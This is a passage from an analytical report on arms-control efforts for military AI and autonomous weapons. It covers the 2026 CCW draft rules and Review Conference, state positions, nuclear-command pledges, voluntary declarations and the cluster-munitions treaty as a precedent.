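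| Sealed attack records | Show afterwards whether a person ordered the strike | Could show where a target came from and how long an officer looked at it | Too late after a launch | Parts exist; full system needs building and testing |
| Monitoring computing power | Misses small models | Detects large-scale training but not use in a headquarters | Misses small specialised models | Staff-based checks are nearly ready; technical ones need research |
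| Cryptographic proofs | Too slow in flight; possible later from stored data | Show which model made a recommendation | Could show which model produced a warning, but only after the decision | Working prototypes |
| Confidence-building and deployment limits | Outsiders can see where armed vehicles are | Depend mostly on what states choose to disclose | Depend mostly on promises | Usable now |

States could try some of these methods before agreeing on any limit. Altmann suggests using sealed attack records first as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming on request that a recording is authentic. For tests of the equipment, he points to the exercise in which Britain and Norway practised dismantling a warhead. Two governments could run a similar exercise with a drone, a console and a staged strike, in which one team tries to forge the record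 and the other tries to detect the forgery.

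## What states have agreed so far

Governments have taken up the legal test for military AI much more readily than the stability test, and none of their agreements on military AI provides for inspections. The most detailed text so far, which is not yet binding, is a set of draft rules for autonomous weapons. An expert group open to all members of the CCW adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years.

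### The draft rules of September 2026

The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, presented the text to governments the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, the text defines autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires control and human judgement over their use, sets out ways to reduce risk from design to deployment, and covers responsibility and accountability.

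The group's draft of December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Negotiators were still settling the definition on the last day, when the chairman explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This removes one difficulty with dual-use software. An attack drone that normally waits for an operator's approval but can also attack without it would seem to count as autonomous on either setting, so nobody has to inspect the setting to classify it. But the category is very broad, and armies that already own such drones are unlikely to accept a ban on all of them.

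The chairman also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if officers have picked out a particular tank formation, because they have then chosen a "specific group of targets". If they only tell the weapon to attack tanks, and it determines which objects to engage, it is still autonomous. The loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles would therefore be covered. A weapon ordered to destroy every tank in a valley could be covered or not, depending on whether anyone had identified those tanks beforehand.

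The draft has a separate paragraph on legal reviews. In the final week, a delegate praised the draft for requiring reviews even after substantive modifications to existing systems, according to another United Nations transcript. If retraining counts as a substantive modification, an army that retrained its munition to recognise tanks with tyres on them might need a new review.

Campaigners and governments disagree about whether the paragraph on reviews creates a duty. In March Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, objected to a phrase that presented such measures as additional to states' legal obligations, because Article 36 already makes reviews obligatory. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol containing Article 36, had the opposite concern and accepted the word "must" only as a description of duties each state already has. On this reading, the paragraph does not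 oblige a government to review its weapons if it had no duty to do so before September.

On testing, the draft requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood. The delegate who praised the paragraph on reviews also mentioned provisions on reliability, predictability, traceability and automation bias. These are the right subjects, but the chairman's summary included no error rate or number of trials, so the draft seems to let each country's reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable.

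States disagreed more over the requirement for human control. In 2025 the United States objected that "human control" was a new term, that humanitarian law did not require it and that states understood it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing duties instead. A delegate who defended the term argued that without human control it would be hard to determine who was legally responsible for a war crime, according to a United Nations transcript. The final text refers to "control and human judgment", which Türkiye does not take to mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Governments might therefore disagree about whether an officer who set the loitering munition's search area and time limit had met the requirement.

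Austria welcomed the consensus but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. The document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), includes a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report.

Verification does not appear in the chairman's summary. Türkiye also put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. An inspector would need access to some of that source code to read the short checkpoint program in a drone's firing system.

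### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference every five years, and only they could turn the group's text into a treaty. Before the conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the CCW's 128. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

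Those numbers mattered little because the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Citing Politico, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. In the last hours, according to the same article, countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands for fear of leaving with nothing.

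On 21 November, the delegates agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The group's previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements" (United Nations, 2025), but it is now supposed to produce the instrument itself. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, and states will choose between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework only when the drafting is finished.

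Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", in a Reuters report carried by The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked states in June to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol, and afterwards regretted that they had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

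### Why governments disagree

Russia maintains that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce war's harm to civilians, but offered no comparison with human soldiers to support this. It also wants each state to decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

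The United States also prefers voluntary norms. Its objection to the term "human control" has some merit, since governments interpret it differently, but a treaty could define the term. Another reason for the preference is military interest in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. American policy has also hardened. The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing one that called for completing the draft rules with a view to negotiations. The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, adopted that resolution by 156 votes to 5.

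In September, China supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 it had proposed banning only weapons that combined several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they learn by themselves in use. Hardly any army wants a weapon it can't stop, so a ban on those terms would leave most autonomous weapons in service.

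European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven that proposed negotiations. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany called for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Britain praised the draft in public and wanted the next mandate to preserve the consensus behind it. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye had resisted binding rules.

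Austria's main legal argument is that without common rules there will be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It also argued that another mandate only for discussion would settle none of the questions left open in September. The new mandate goes somewhat beyond discussion, but it keeps the consensus rule under which those questions stayed open.

The ICRC makes both a moral and a legal argument. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was a moral red line, which better technology could not change. The legal argument is that the commander remains answerable for an attack, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. A government could meet the legal argument with better testing and clear lines of command, but not the moral one, so the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the others. In August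 the ICRC called the group's draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for a treaty, but asked for additions.

### Stability and nuclear command

The chairman's list of topics in the CCW draft does not include stability, because the convention's purpose is to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Two drone swarms that attack only each other, far from any civilian, might comply with every rule of humanitarian law and still start a war within seconds. A requirement for human judgement could slow such an exchange, but only if it applied to each decision to fire. If an officer could meet it by approving the mission in advance, the swarms would react to each other just as fast as without it.

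States have addressed stability mainly through promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022, for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement China had made with the United States.

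The Western promise covers informing a decision, which should include warning systems and the advice a leader receives, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. The fully automated warning chain that Lin described would arguably break the Western promise but not the Biden-Xi statement. Neither text defines human control, and Russia took part in neither.

The Lima statement is still useful. It took years of contacts to get China to join any statement on the subject, and each side gives up little by making the promise, because a secret automatic launch system deters nobody. The statement would be more valuable if the two governments also explained to each other, in general terms and without showing any code, which warning and command tasks they leave to software.

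In November 2025 the First Committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It urged nuclear powers to keep such systems under human control. Russia and the United States voted against it, though the United States had already made much the same promise twice. The American vote shows how narrow the existing consensus is. A government may state its own policy and still refuse to let states without nuclear weapons turn it into an international standard.

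### Voluntary declarations

Outside the UN, governments have signed several declarations that cover military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that join commit to conduct legal reviews, train staff to understand a system's limits, test it throughout its working life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included the promise on nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it before other states joined in November 2023.

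The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summits' texts has fallen.

| Text | Supporting states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
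| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The texts became more specific over the same period. In the first call to action, states mostly promised to keep talking. The Seoul blueprint restored the commitment to human control in nuclear decisions, and the A Coruña declaration included risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. More detail gives governments more to object to, but the American refusal in 2026 is also consistent with Washington's general turn against international rules for AI.

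None of these declarations lets anyone check whether a supporter keeps its promises. The A Coruña text comes closest, by encouraging states to exchange information on their national procedures where national security allows. This is a confidence-building measure, much like the exchange that France proposed for legal reviews.

### A treaty without consensus

Some observers and former military officers think states should prepare to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW if its consensus rule keeps blocking one. There is a precedent in cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, including some that don't explode at first and kill civilians years later. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Three months later Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

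The convention now has more than 110 members. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, almost 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million small bombs. The treaty also influenced some outsiders for a time. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, partly because of the controversy over them.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine stayed out of the convention on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania feared a Russian attack and left the convention in March 2025, the first member to do so. A ban that leaves out a country's most likely enemy protects civilians mainly from the country's own army and its allies. That protection is worth having, but it does not give the member the assurance about its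 rival that arms control between adversaries is supposed to provide.

The convention has no inspectors. Members report on their stocks every year and can ask one another for explanations. This has worked reasonably well because a stockpile consists of objects that a government can count and destroy in front of witnesses. A government that gave up autonomous attacks would usually keep the drones and change their software, so an annual report would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

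Cluster munitions also had a visible and distinctive effect, and campaigners could show unexploded bombs in fields and the people they had maimed. The UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but NPR reports that humans still control such weapons remotely. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most of these deaths, and a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether software chose the target.

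The drafters in Dublin treated a simple form of autonomy as a safeguard. The ban exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself. Some artillery shells that meet these conditions release two submunitions, which search the ground below for armoured vehicles and fire without further orders. States that want to ban autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to keep this exception.

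The effect of a new treaty on autonomous weapons would depend largely on which military powers joined. Germany and Britain accounted for more than half of the small bombs destroyed under the cluster munitions treaty, and France and Japan also gave up stocks. Britain and Japan now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons, while Germany and France want something less than a fully binding treaty. Without these four, a new treaty would mostly bind countries that have few such weapons. Brazil, one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in November, never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so support for talks doesn't guarantee membership.

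Positions can change once negotiations begin. Until the last days of the talks in Dublin, Britain hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown then agreed to give them all up. The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote. The major powers had helped draft it, although Russia abstained from the vote and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

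If the expert group produces a detailed text by 2028 and one or two states block it, the others could take that text to the General Assembly or to a separate conference. They would save years of drafting and keep wording that American, Russian and Chinese officials had already negotiated. However, those officials may weaken the text during the negotiations in return for a consensus that is never reached.
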